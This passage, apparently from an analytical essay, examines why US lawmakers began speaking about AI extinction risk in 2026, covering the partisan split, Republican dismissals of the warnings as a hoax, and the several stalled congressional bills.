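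The sacrifice also did not convince people who already suspected hype. A week later, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the real reason for talk of a slowdown might be the finances of Anthropic and OpenAI, which were burning through investors' money. The first officials probably responded to the simpler fact that named scientists with relevant jobs had said "we" and a hundred million people had seen it. Earlier resignations over safety at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not drawn a similar response, perhaps because they reached a smaller audience and came before the incidents.

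The last explanation, that officials spoke because others had, fits what happened in September. People who had long been outspoken, such as Sanders and Lieu, were among the first to respond, and dozens followed within three days. Solender and BNN Bloomberg together name eleven members who wanted some kind of action, and only three of them, Sanders, Lieu and Moran, were on the January list of about 20 who took AGI seriously. So at least some of the members seem to have been new to the issue, although reporters look for new voices and the other eight may have spoken between January and September.

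All of these members read the same posts on the same day, so their behavior would look the same whether they were reacting to the news or copying the first few members to respond. ControlAI's results in Britain are no easier to interpret.

The clearest sign that officials watch one another comes from the Republicans. A handful joined the early calls for action. Trump then dismissed the danger on the 10th, Johnson did so on the 13th, and Trump called it a hoax on the 14th. By 23 September, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) was describing Republicans who trusted the technology, distrusted the companies and dismissed the warnings as a money grab. Granovetter's point that friends influence people more than strangers do applies here, since one post from the president may have discouraged a Republican more than thirty Democrats calling for urgent action encouraged him. But the timing is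 also consistent with these Republicans never having been worried and not having been asked until then.

Ambition is a fifth possibility. Coxon resigned eight weeks before an election. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom* describes AI as a fast route to name recognition and credibility within a party, and quotes a Democratic consultant on the ambitious politicians "who love to go running towards the light". The piece is about AI in general, and hardly anyone built a campaign on extinction. But if raising the subject can now help a career, the increase in speeches doesn't necessarily mean that more officials are frightened. Many may already have been frightened in 2023, when few gave speeches.

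The dates suggest that better AI brought members to the subject over several years, that the July incidents gave them something to cite, and that a few scientists with a huge audience set off the rush. Officials watching one another probably made the rush larger among Democrats and smaller among Republicans, but nobody has the interviews that would confirm this.

### What did not change

The ridicule continued, but the accusation changed. In 2023 the joke was that the danger came from films. In 2026 Trump called it a hoax, Republicans called it a money grab, and Wimbish and Dayen called it hysterics. They mostly complained about who gains from the fear. This accusation is easier to answer with evidence, since a critic can check who owns shares in what, but it is harder on officials because many of them had relied on company insiders to protect them from ridicule.

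Members were also still careful about their own words. No one named in Solender's story gave a personal estimate of how likely extinction is. Sanders wrote that "the very people building this technology admit" the danger, much as Sunak had put it three years earlier. Officials were demanding action on the risk but still describing it in other people's words. Some sceptics were careful too, like the senior committee Democrat who would voice doubts about Coxon only anonymously.

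The alarm also produced no federal law before the election. By mid-September members of Congress had at least five proposals. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted large developers to publish safety plans, but their bill would also block state laws on AI development for three years, which put off many safety advocates. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. Lieu and Moran wanted a compulsory "kill switch". John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on an unreleased bill. Sanders and Casar wanted their ban. Roll Call found that none of the proposals had enough support to pass. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reported little agreement on whether Washington should intervene at all. Common Dreams quoted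 a critic who noted that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no hearings on AI scheduled for four months. California did pass a law on independent auditors for AI in September.

Some obstacles had nothing to do with fear of seeming foolish. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a special committee on AI, and Lieu had already privately pitched the idea to his party's leaders. Solender's sources said the idea had wide support, but that some members objected because it might take work away from committees they sat on. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided. Many Democrats preferred to wait until 2027, when they hoped to be in charge.

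In late 2026 the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, took up the idea of a joint congressional committee on AI in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. It wants the House and Senate to jointly examine the danger of AI that does its own research, which it describes as a potential "threat to the world". A strong bill would still need the signature of a president who has called the danger from AI a hoax.
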